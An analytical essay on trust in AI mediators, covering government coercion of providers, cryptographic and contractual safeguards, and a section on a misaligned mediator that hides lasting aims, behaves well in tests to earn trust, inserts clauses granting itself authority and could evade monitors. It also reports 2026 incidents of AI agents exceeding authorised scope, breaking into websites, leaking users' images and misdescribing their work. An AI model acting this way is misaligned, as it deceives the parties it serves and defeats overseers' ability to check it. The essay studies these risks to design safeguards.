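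An article in IESE Insight predicted that even one exclusion from Swift would give countries a reason to build other systems, and that the war in Ukraine meant the end of Swift as we know it. Countries that expected to be cut off did build alternatives, but most others kept using Swift.

Reducing reliance on one power can also mean relying more on another. Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry found in *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (2025) that the dollar's share of foreign banks' lending to Russia fell from 65% in 2014 to 25% in 2021, while the euro's share rose from 20% to 45%. The EU had also imposed sanctions on Russia, and in 2022 it required Swift to disconnect Russian banks.

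### A neutral company with secret owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had weakened the encryption in many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

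Both governments owned the Swiss company, so neither needed legal authority over it. This is an extreme case of capture by an owner. Customers knew their supplier was in Switzerland but not who it worked for, and they had little reason to leave because the machines seemed to work well. A government that used an AI mediator only to eavesdrop might go unnoticed for just as long.

### Pressure on AI companies

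In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over how the military could use them. Anthropic refused to let the models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes and argued that a private company can't dictate how the government uses technology in a security emergency. After talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued, calling this illegal retaliation. An appeals court refused to suspend the label in April, while another judge had blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*.

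On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including foreign staff at Anthropic. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no reasons, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter cited laws on exporting civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The Commerce Department declined to comment, so the only detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the method had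 revealed only minor, already known software flaws, and that other companies' models could be made to do much the same.

The government's concern was plausible, since Anthropic itself had kept an earlier model in the Mythos line from general release because of its hacking abilities. Both sides agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes Anthropic's objection that this should happen through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

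The order also shows that the conditions for cutting others off can change. In 2019 the American government seemed to lack the institutions to make its technology companies do this, but by 2026 officials had found a way to do it with a letter under export law.

A third dispute involves the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected.

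### What a government could do to an AI mediator

Suppose two countries are dividing 100 fishing licences. The northern country would accept as few as 40 and the southern country as few as 30, and each tells only the AI mediator its minimum. If the mediator splits the remaining 30 evenly, the north gets 55 licences and the south gets 45.

Now suppose a third government can read the mediator's records and is friendly with the south. It tells the south the north's minimum. The south offers 41 and refuses to move, and the north eventually accepts. The south has gained 14 licences, and the north may think it faced a tough negotiator.

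The third government could also wait until just before the fishing season and then have the mediator switched off, which would hurt whichever country needed an agreement sooner.

It could even order the company to change the mediator so that it proposed 48 licences for the north instead of 55. Swift only passes on messages that banks have written, so Farrell and Newman didn't need to consider this kind of order. A mediator writes the proposals, and the parties would find a small bias in them much harder to notice than a shutdown. No government is publicly known to have done any of these things to an AI mediator.

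A government could get this control through the developer, the computers or the staff. The June order went to the developer and applied anywhere in the world, so running Fable 5 in a Norwegian data centre wouldn't have avoided it. The Treasury obtained the records of a Belgian cooperative because one of its data centres was in Virginia. Staff can change the system or read its records, and each of them must obey some country's laws. A Swiss mediation company that rents an American model and runs it on computers in Ireland is therefore exposed to at least three sets of authorities.

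Firms face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a Canadian bakery and an American oven maker had been using a mediator built on Fable 5, the order would have barred only the Canadians, but both firms would have lost the mediator.

However, a mediator is easier to replace than Swift. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so an operator could have moved the talks to one of them the same evening, though it would have had to repeat any tests for bias. If the parties feared the American government, they would have needed a model from outside the United States.

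### Ways to limit a government's power

One possible safeguard is for the two fishing countries to own their mediator jointly, as about 2,400 financial institutions own Swift. Joint ownership helps protect against a private owner, which is partly why European banks wanted Swift. It has done little against governments. Russia's central bank belonged to a forum on Swift's oversight that was set up in 2012, but Russian banks still lost access in 2022. Open joint ownership would at least make it harder for a government to buy the mediator in secret, as happened with Crypto AG.

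The countries could also host the mediator at several sites. How much this helps depends on whether each site has a complete copy of the records. The possibilities for three sites in three countries are as follows.

| Arrangement | Governments needed to read the records | Governments needed to stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| One site only | 1 | 1 |
| A full copy at each of three sites | Any 1 | All 3 |
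| Records split so that all three parts are needed | All 3 | Any 1 |
| Records split so that any two parts are enough | Any 2 | Any 2 |

Extra copies keep the service running but give more governments a way to read the records. Swift had full copies on both sides of the Atlantic in 2001, so one subpoena in the United States was enough to obtain the records. The last arrangement is a reasonable compromise if the three governments are unlikely to work together, but the EU and the United States worked together on both Swift's data and the 2012 sanctions.

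Splitting the records across three sites doesn't help if one government can command the company that runs all three. Control would have to be split too, so that no single company or team could change the mediator or reassemble the records.

A treaty could give the mediator immunity, with the signing states promising not to search or command it. Swift tried to get similar treatment without a treaty by claiming to be like a telephone company, but this failed under serious pressure. A treaty would give the mediator a stronger legal position, but only in countries that joined. The International Criminal Court has immunities under its founding treaty, but the United States isn't a member, and an American company provided Khan's email. A treaty for an AI mediator would therefore need to include the countries where its developer and cloud provider are based, and to protect those suppliers too. States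 with more power over AI companies would give up more by signing.

The remaining argument is that governments will restrain themselves because abuse drives users away. Farrell and Newman thought the greatest risk to American power was that European allies would leave, since they could build alternatives. Evidence so far suggests that this restraint is weak in payments, because thousands of banks would have to move together. Switching mediators is easier because only the two countries using one have to agree, so a government that openly cut off some of a mediator's users could quickly lose the others. The risk of losing users is smaller if the government listens secretly. Governments kept buying from Crypto AG for decades because they didn't know who owned it.

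## A misaligned AI in the role of trusted mediator

A misaligned AI mediator with aims of its own would be a problem because it would already have everything the parties had told it. A government that wants to exploit the mediator, by contrast, first has to get hold of its records or instructions.

Suppose 200 food firms in one region use the same AI mediator for disputes over things like late oven deliveries and damp flour. At first it only suggests settlements. These work well, so the firms name it in their standard contracts, and soon it drafts the contracts too. Later they let it decide who has broken a contract, because ordinary arbitration is slow. Finally they give it control of their escrow accounts, because the winners are tired of waiting for their money. Every firm agrees to each step, and each step saves it money.

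By then the system has information on which firms are short of cash and what each would settle for. A bakery and its mill each learn most of what they know about the other's intentions from the mediator. The system also writes the agreements, judges breaches and moves the money. If it were pursuing power over these firms, it would already have a good deal of it without anyone having seen it seize any.

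### Four premises

The danger depends on four things being true:

1. The system has aims of its own that last from one dispute to the next.
2. It can hide them from its developer, its operator and the parties.
3. The parties usually do what it suggests.
4. Removing it would cost them a lot.

A misaligned AI mediator would have a reason to seek influence only if it had lasting aims, and it would soon be removed if it couldn't hide them. It would have little power to misuse if the parties often ignored its advice, and it wouldn't keep that power for long if they could stop using it at short notice. The position would be just as useful to someone who had secretly trained the system to pursue that person's aims.

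Moderate doubts about each premise add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each of the four premises had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. These percentages are invented, but they help explain why people who disagree only a little about each premise can disagree a lot about the danger.

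### Why an AI system might want the position

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a general argument of this kind. Many aims are easier to achieve with money, information and influence, so an AI system that plans ahead and understands this has a reason to acquire them, whatever its final goals are. Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance that such systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He called the estimate highly unstable and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

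His argument concerns capable AI systems in any job. It gives no special reason to fear mediators, but it bears on all four premises.

An AI mediator with long-term goals has a reason to be patient. It might suggest excellent settlements for a decade to earn trust it could exploit later, whereas a system whose only goal is to settle today's flour dispute would gain nothing from that trust.

Such a system would also have a reason to behave well in tests, because passing them gets it deployed. Carlsmith warns that penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies its testers can detect. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness in a very capable mediator than in a simple one.

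Carlsmith expects people to rely on such systems even when they suspect a problem. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or plan election campaigns for anyone who offers the right rewards. Candidates who refused the chimpanzees' help would lose to those who accepted it. A bakery that insisted on a slow human mediator might likewise lose business to one that used an AI mediator to settle its disputes overnight.

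On removal, he stresses that wanting power is much easier than getting it. He lists resources that a power-seeking system could use, and a mediator's job would supply only some of them. Confidentiality would hide much of what the mediator did, since nobody else reads both sides' messages. It would have influence over the parties and, if it controlled escrow accounts, money. The job wouldn't give it extra computing power, access to other computer systems, or control of factories or weapons. A misaligned mediator could therefore do little to stop its operator from switching it off, except try to change the operator's mind.

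### Losing control without a plan

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system intending it. In the paper's account, institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. States need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and officials can refuse an order. If AI systems can do the same work better or more cheaply, competition will push everyone to use them, and institutions will have less reason to provide what people want.

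This version of the argument depends on only two of the premises, that the parties defer to the mediator and that removing it is difficult, so proof that the system had no hidden aims wouldn't refute it.

Kulveit and colleagues write about the economy, culture and the state. They don't single out mediators, but their discussion of the law comes closest. AI systems already help draft contracts, and they might one day interpret laws and decide cases. The rules could then become so complex that people couldn't follow them without an AI's help.

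Something similar could happen to the 200 food firms. In the first year, the bakery's director reads every proposal and argues with some of them. After five years he accepts them unread, because they have always been reasonable. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in skills that AI seems likely to take over, and in this case young lawyers stop learning to negotiate flour contracts. The mediator becomes harder to remove each year that the firms defer to it, and after ten years hardly anyone in the region can do its job.

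The cost of leaving limits how bad the service can get before firms abandon it. If going back to human mediators would cost each firm 5,000 euros a year, the AI system's work could get worse by nearly that much before any firm gained by leaving. For 200 firms, that comes to as much as a million euros a year. The firms could lose this money without anyone else gaining it, through contracts that are easy for software to process but don't suit the firms. A bakery with 50 suppliers would also need all 50 to agree before it could replace the mediator in every contract.

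Some human mediators would refuse to take part in something they found wrong, such as helping two bakeries fix prices. An AI mediator might refuse too, but only if its developer had trained it to and its operator had not changed that training.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), one of the few works to criticise gradual scenarios as a group, points out that they assume, openly or not, that AI will keep advancing without interruption. That assumption matters less for mediation than for the economy as a whole, because the food firms could come to depend on a mediator that never improved, as long as it was already good enough for them to stop checking its work.

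Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and investing in tools for collective bargaining. They also favour rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such rules to be mostly a stopgap, because the more money a rule costs, the greater the temptation to get around it. A director who must approve every settlement, for example, could easily start signing them without review. Tracking how often the parties change or reject the mediator's proposals could help reveal this. A steady fall might instead mean that the proposals were improving, so it would also help to check whether the firms could still settle a few disputes without the mediator.

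### One model on every side

An AI delegate gives its owner less protection from a bad mediator if both run on the same model.

Suppose the mediator adds a clause to the flour settlement giving itself the final say in all later disputes between the bakery and the mill. Each firm asks its delegate whether to sign. If each delegate has a 70% chance of spotting the problem, and they make mistakes independently, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, both will miss it 30% of the time. If the model is misaligned and the clause serves its goals, both delegates might raise no objection.

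The two directors would see three systems agree and might mistake this for three independent opinions. The copies wouldn't need to exchange secret messages, because each would favour the clause for the same reason.

Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than it seems, because the leading models already share many of their errors. Apparently nobody has measured whether they would also share unintended aims. An aim that arose by accident in one company's training might not arise in another's. But a more capable mediator might also talk a weaker delegate into agreeing.

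An operator could instead use an older model that is good enough to mediate but probably too weak to keep up a long deception. The mediator in the jersey dispute ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model, so mediation may not need the newest models. The operator could also run an older model alongside a newer one and have a person look into any large difference between their proposals.

One argument for using the same model on both sides is that two delegates that can predict each other well may be better able to rely on each other's promises. This is an advantage only if the model serves both owners faithfully.

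### What AI agents did in 2026

Recent evidence supports some premises more strongly than others. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it described its work to users. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* could not identify those evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

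A mediator that misreported its own actions would be nearly useless. If it told the bakery that the mill had rejected 5,000 euros, the bakery would have to ask the mill to find out whether the offer had ever been delivered.

Earlier models had already exceeded their authority outside the laboratory. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, and Australia's public health insurance system. Last month OpenAI said the agents had also targeted websites belonging to the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing websites.

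The posted images may be the most relevant to mediation, although they are the least dramatic. A mediator holds many documents that one side must not see, and a single careless disclosure could decide a dispute.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute.

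These cases are good evidence that AI agents sometimes overstep their instructions and misdescribe what they have done. They are much weaker evidence of lasting aims, because an agent can break rules by trying too hard to finish its task. Jain described to the Wall Street Journal a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult work and keeping it from doing things nobody authorised. A mediator with the same fault might falsely tell the mill that the bakery was about to sue, just to get a settlement. That would harm the mill, but it wouldn't be part of a plan to gain power.

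There is also evidence that developers can catch such behaviour. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release and cancelled a planned launch because of them. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to work offline. Mint reports that a monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That is quick for an investigation, but a service that handled 10,000 disputes a day would settle more than 1,000 in that time.

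In a report on misalignment that Engadget quotes, OpenAI wrote that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The admission is more believable because OpenAI sells these models and has commercial reasons to claim the opposite.

### Why a mediator may be safer than other agents

None of the agents in these incidents was working as a mediator, and some features of that job should make an AI system easier to control.

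A mediator has to read documents and exchange messages with the parties, but it doesn't need open internet access, a bank account or permission to run programs. An agent without these could not have done most of what OpenAI's agents did. This weakens the premise that a mediator would be hard to remove, because a system that can't copy itself or pay anyone has few ways to resist its operator. Withholding these tools does little to limit a mediator's influence over the parties, since a persuasive system can influence them through messages alone.

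The operator could also start a fresh copy of the mediator for each dispute and delete its records afterwards, so the copy that settled the flour dispute would know nothing about the oven. This responds to the premise about lasting aims, and Carlsmith agrees that systems with short-term aims have weaker reasons to deceive people or gather resources. But deleting a copy's records doesn't remove an aim it acquired in training, so a thousand fresh copies could each slip the same clause into a contract. Carlsmith also expects demand for systems that pursue long-term goals. The food firms would probably want a mediator that remembered them and checked whether last year's settlement had held.

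A narrow system would be less able to hide its aims or resist removal. Carlsmith's example is a system skilled at one kind of science but not at hacking or persuasion, which could be just as useful for curing cancer and much less dangerous. Mediation is harder to narrow in this way because understanding and persuading people is part of the work. It may also be cheaper to use a general model than to build a specialized one. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find new security flaws and exploit them without human help. A mediator built on that model would have those abilities even though its job was narrow.

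Finally, a mediator may be easier to watch. Nearly everything it does is text, so an independent monitor could read all of it if the parties agreed to let the monitor see their secrets, and that makes the mediator's aims harder to hide. But a biased proposal of 6,800 euros for damp flour is harder to identify than the actions of the model that reached the chatbot, which had clearly broken a rule because it was supposed to be offline. Paired test cases can reveal a constant bias, but a capable system might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

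These replies barely address the premise about deference. The parties could defer less by getting a second opinion on important proposals and settling some disputes without the mediator. Both measures cost money, so firms under pressure will be tempted to stop doing them.

### How the risk changes with authority

A misaligned system would gain different things at each level of authority, and the parties would have different ways to limit the damage.

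| The system's authority | What a misaligned system would gain | What a party could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the parties talk | Both sides' secrets, and influence over what each believes | Leave, or talk to the other side directly |
| Proposes terms | A chance to shape agreements, including who handles later disputes | Refuse to sign |
| Decides | The power to say who owes what | Ask a court to set the decision aside on narrow grounds |
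| Enforces | Control of the money | Sue to get it back |

At the first two levels, the system has to keep the parties' trust, because they can walk away from any proposal. Once it can make binding decisions, a party that has stopped trusting it still has to obey. The contract then requires the deference that the argument assumes, however persuasive the system is. A system that also enforces its decisions is harder to remove, because firms can't easily drop a system that is holding their money.

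However, the mediator learns the most secrets, because it can hear each side alone. A single system that does all four jobs is therefore the most dangerous arrangement, because it could use what a bakery admitted in private when it ruled against the bakery and emptied its escrow account. Commercial law largely keeps these jobs apart, and the food firms could do the same by giving them to separate systems, but this would offer little protection if all the systems ran on the same model.

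## Ways to need less trust in the mediator

Separating the mediator's jobs can limit the harm a bad system does. The food firms could also keep their secrets from the mediator, check which program it runs, or compare its proposals with those of other mediators. Each measure addresses only some failures, and several interfere with each other.

### Calculating without a mediator

The bakery and the mill might want to know whether a deal is possible before paying anyone to help with the damp flour. The bakery would pay up to 7,000 euros and the mill would take 3,000 or more. Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods, lets several parties calculate a result from their private data and learn only the result.

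One such method scrambles numbers so that the result is the same whichever firm goes first. Each firm picks a secret number, raises a price to that power and keeps the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number, 23 in this example. The prices range from 1 to 10, in thousands of euros.

1. The bakery's secret number is 3. Its limit is 7, and 7³ is 343, which leaves a remainder of 21. It sends 21 to the mill.
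2. The mill's secret number is 5. It scrambles the 21 again, gets 14 and sends that back.
3. The mill scrambles every price it would accept, from 3 to 10, and sends the results in random order. The 7 on its list becomes 17. It adds two dummy entries so that the length of the list doesn't give away its limit.
4. The bakery scrambles each entry with its own secret number. The 17 becomes 14, which matches the number from step 2, so a deal is possible.

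If the bakery's limit had been 2, it would have found no match, and neither firm would have learned the other's figure. With a prime as small as 23, either firm could work backwards by trial and error, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long and take further precautions. *Privacy and Data Balkanization* (2020) describes a similar protocol for a buyer's bid and a seller's lowest price.

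This removes the risk that a mediator leaks the limits or takes a bribe. It doesn't stop the firms from lying about their limits, and the answer can reveal too much. A bakery that could repeat the test with different limits would find the mill's limit within four tries. If the calculation also set a price halfway between the limits, the bakery would see 5,000 euros and could work out that the mill would have accepted 3,000.

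In January 2008, Danish farmers used multi-party computation to trade rights to grow sugar beet. ERCIM News' *Trading sugar beet quotas* explains that bids would reveal a farmer's finances, so farmers didn't want Danisco, the company that bought their beets, to run the auction. The growers' association was also unacceptable as sole auctioneer, because the contracts could serve as security for farmers' debts to Danisco. Hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive. Danisco, the association and a research project therefore each ran one of three computers that jointly carried out the auction. According to Copenhagen Business School's notice *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008), the computers set the price from about 2,400 bids without decrypting any. The bids stayed secret only as long as the operators didn't pool the data on their computers.

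Cryptography can also replace some of a mediator's advice, such as the cards she drew for the loading bay. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) describes a proof that four or more players can reproduce a mediator's advice just by talking among themselves. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) reports that with cryptography even two players can come very close, provided each acts in its own interest. If one of them might act erratically at its own expense, two or three players can't do it in general. These results cover advice that players are free to ignore, so they don't help with enforcement.

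Comparing price limits is easy to write as a formula, but most bargaining isn't. To settle the quarrel over the late oven with a formula, the firms would have to specify beforehand how to trade off a discount, an apology, two years of servicing and any terms that neither has thought of yet. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) points out that ordinary language is often too imprecise to translate into an exact mathematical function.

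A language model is a long calculation, so the firms could in principle run a whole model under encryption. But *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of one) with a small model. At that speed, a 200-word proposal would take at least 17 hours.

### A language model in a secure enclave

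A secure enclave is hardware that isolates a running program from the machine's operator and can attest to which program is running. Shumailov and colleagues propose using a language model in this kind of protected setting as the trusted third party, an arrangement they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

In the flour dispute, the firms would first inspect and agree on the model, its instructions, and what may go in and come out. The chip would then compute a digital fingerprint of the program and sign it, along with a fresh random number from the firms, using a key that the operator can't reach. The random number would prevent anyone from reusing an old signature. If the fingerprint matched the version they had inspected, each firm would encrypt its papers so that only the enclave could read them. A filter would block any reply outside the agreed format, which might allow only "deal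 possible" or "no deal". Finally, the system would erase everything, so it couldn't use the mill's secrets in a later dispute.

This protects the firms from an operator who reads their papers or secretly swaps the program. It would also let them verify that a mediator is committed to giving up in some cases, as Hörner and colleagues' plan requires.

Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether it was fair. If the agreed model tends to favour sellers, the enclave will still certify that this model proposed 6,800 euros. The firms can't find such a bias by reading billions of numerical settings, so they still need an auditor to test the model on paired cases. Attestation makes that audit more useful, because the firms can check that they are using the version the auditor tested.

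Full inspection also requires an open model. With a secret commercial model, the firms would have to trust the developer about what the fingerprint represents. But an open model lets each firm test its submission privately on its own copy of the mediator and rewrite it until the result favors that firm.

The model also has to be good at the job. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now well out of date, to check solutions to a thousand small colouring puzzles, and it was right only 35% of the time. It more often wrote a correct program for checking them. This suggests letting a model read the correspondence while ordinary software does the arithmetic.

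An enclave doesn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its replies. Duddu and He built a working version with three small models and tested them with questions about documents that contained sensitive details. When the questions were designed to extract those details, two of the unprotected models revealed them every time and the third more than half the time. Duddu and He then retrained the models to resist such questions and had another model check and rewrite their answers. Leaks fell to 1% to 3% for the same kind of questions, and to 5% or less for indirect ones. An answer took two or three seconds. The check added about nine seconds and a rewrite another 29, while attestation added almost nothing.

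Those results provide little evidence about negotiation, because the sensitive details were names, places, dates and contact details. A mediator can easily leave out a name, but the lowest price the mill would accept is harder to conceal because it should influence every proposal the mediator makes.

The firms must also trust the maker of the chip. Shumailov and colleagues in 2025 and Duddu and He in 2026 warned that attackers may still get secrets out of enclaves through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes. Duddu and He's version relies on two American companies, Intel and Nvidia. An enclave also can't stop a government from shutting it down. Forethought suggests investigating whether two parties could verify the program on a computer in the room with them, which would at least reduce their reliance on a distant operator.

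AI laboratories might use an enclave to explore a joint slowdown. Each laboratory would tell the mediator what it would really accept, and the mediator would announce either the minimum terms of a deal or that no deal was possible. If the negotiation failed, the mediator would delete everything, so a laboratory could make a generous offer without showing its rivals how far it would go. This is an untested sketch. With only two laboratories, one that had offered generous terms could infer from a failure that the other wanted more. Even if they reached a deal, the laboratories would still need a way to check that each had slowed down.

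### Contracts that software checks

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to hold AI agents to an agreement without a judge. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's 300 euro fee.

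Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the contract in every situation the parties have modelled. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the agent does the harder work.

If the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has a rating of 5, the booking fails because no valid proof exists. An attempt to send the passport to an address from a fraudulent email fails for the same reason. The Airlock blocks both without having to recognise greed or fraud. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

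The Airlock, like a delegated mediator, could handle the bakery's instalments more easily than the oven maker's free servicing, because it would have to rely on someone's report that an engineer came.

The parties also have to state precisely what they want. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. For matters of judgment, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties appoint an AI model with fixed instructions and treat its verdict as true. They are then trusting an arbitrator again, though only on these matters, and a hotel might sway it with a flattering description. Ciliberto and colleagues have proved that the contract's terms hold under their assumptions, but they haven't yet tested whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough for real work.

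The Airlock also doesn't protect outsiders. The two bakeries could agree never to sell a crate of bread for less than 60 euros. That term is unusually easy to write as a formula, and the Airlock would block any attempt to charge less. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure.

### Several mediators instead of one

When a question needs judgment, the parties can ask more than one mediator. Suppose three mediators decide whether the flour was already damp when it left the mill. Each is wrong in 5% of such cases, and the firms follow the majority. If the mediators' errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³).

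If one shared fault causes all the errors, the three are wrong in the same cases, and the majority is still wrong 5% of the time. If a shared fault affects 3% of cases and the remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3.1% of the time. Leading models share many of their errors, so a panel of them would probably be wrong more than 0.7% of the time.

To set a price, the firms could ask three mediators and use the middle proposal. If two honest mediators suggest 4,900 and 5,100 euros and a biased one suggests 6,800, the bakery pays 5,100. One biased mediator cannot push the price outside the range set by the two honest ones.

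The firms can also treat a disagreement as a signal to involve a person. If the three mediators' errors on the yes-or-no question are independent, they would disagree in about 14% of cases, and all three would be wrong in only one case in 8,000. But with a panel, three systems receive the firms' secrets instead of one. If each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 3%.

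### Appeals, audits, narrow mandates and exit

Older safeguards, such as appeals, need no new technology. An appeal helps only a party that knows something has gone wrong. The bakery could appeal against a ruling that ignored its moisture tests, but not against a bias it never noticed. Appeals also delay payment and require a reviewer to read the file.

A narrow mandate limits what a bad mediator can do. The 200 food firms could restrict their mediator to disputes under 10,000 euros and forbid it to write clauses about future disputes or hold escrow money. But a mediator with a narrow mandate may miss good trades. If it can discuss only the disputed delivery of flour, it can't offer the mill a larger order next year in return for a lower payment now, and the firms may need a second round of talks.

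If the firms can leave easily, the mediator is more likely to lose them when its quality declines or its bias grows. The firms could sign short contracts, keep their records in a form that another mediator can read, and still take some disputes to human mediators. These measures would slow settlements and let more people see the firms' records. The firms should be able to leave only between disputes, because the commitment problem would return if a firm could withdraw a promise it had delegated or escape an arbitration it was losing.

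| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves untouched | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | A third party that leaks secrets | Lies by the parties; questions without a formula | Very slow for complex questions |
| Secure enclave | An operator that reads secrets or swaps the program | Bias in the agreed model; a shutdown | Little choice of models; slower replies if a second model checks them |
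| Proof-carrying contract | An agent that breaks precise terms | Badly written terms; harm to outsiders | Time spent writing terms and finding proofs |
| Panel | One mediator's errors or bias | Shared faults | More systems hear the secrets |
| Appeal | A decision that the loser knows is wrong | Bias that nobody notices | Later payment; a reviewer reads the file |
| Outcome audit | Repeated bias; harm to outsiders | Small or rare biases | Somebody must keep records |
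| Narrow mandate | A mediator that accumulates power | Bias within its remit | Missed trades; extra rounds of talks |
| Easy exit | Dependence on one mediator | Faults that the alternatives share | Slower settlements; records that move around |

Auditing a mediator's outcomes requires records that the enclave is supposed to delete. An auditor checking whether the mediator favors one party can partly avoid this conflict by testing the same version on invented cases, which contain no real secrets. But these tests can't reveal that two real bakeries used the mediator to fix the price of bread. An investigator would need the bakeries' actual agreement, and an enclave that deletes it hides it from the competition authority as well as from the operator.

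The firms could instead keep an encrypted copy of each final agreement for a few years, which only a court and an independent auditor together could unlock. The private messages could still be deleted. This offers less secrecy, so some honest firms would share less. But unlike complete deletion, it would discourage the bakeries from using the mediator for their cartel.
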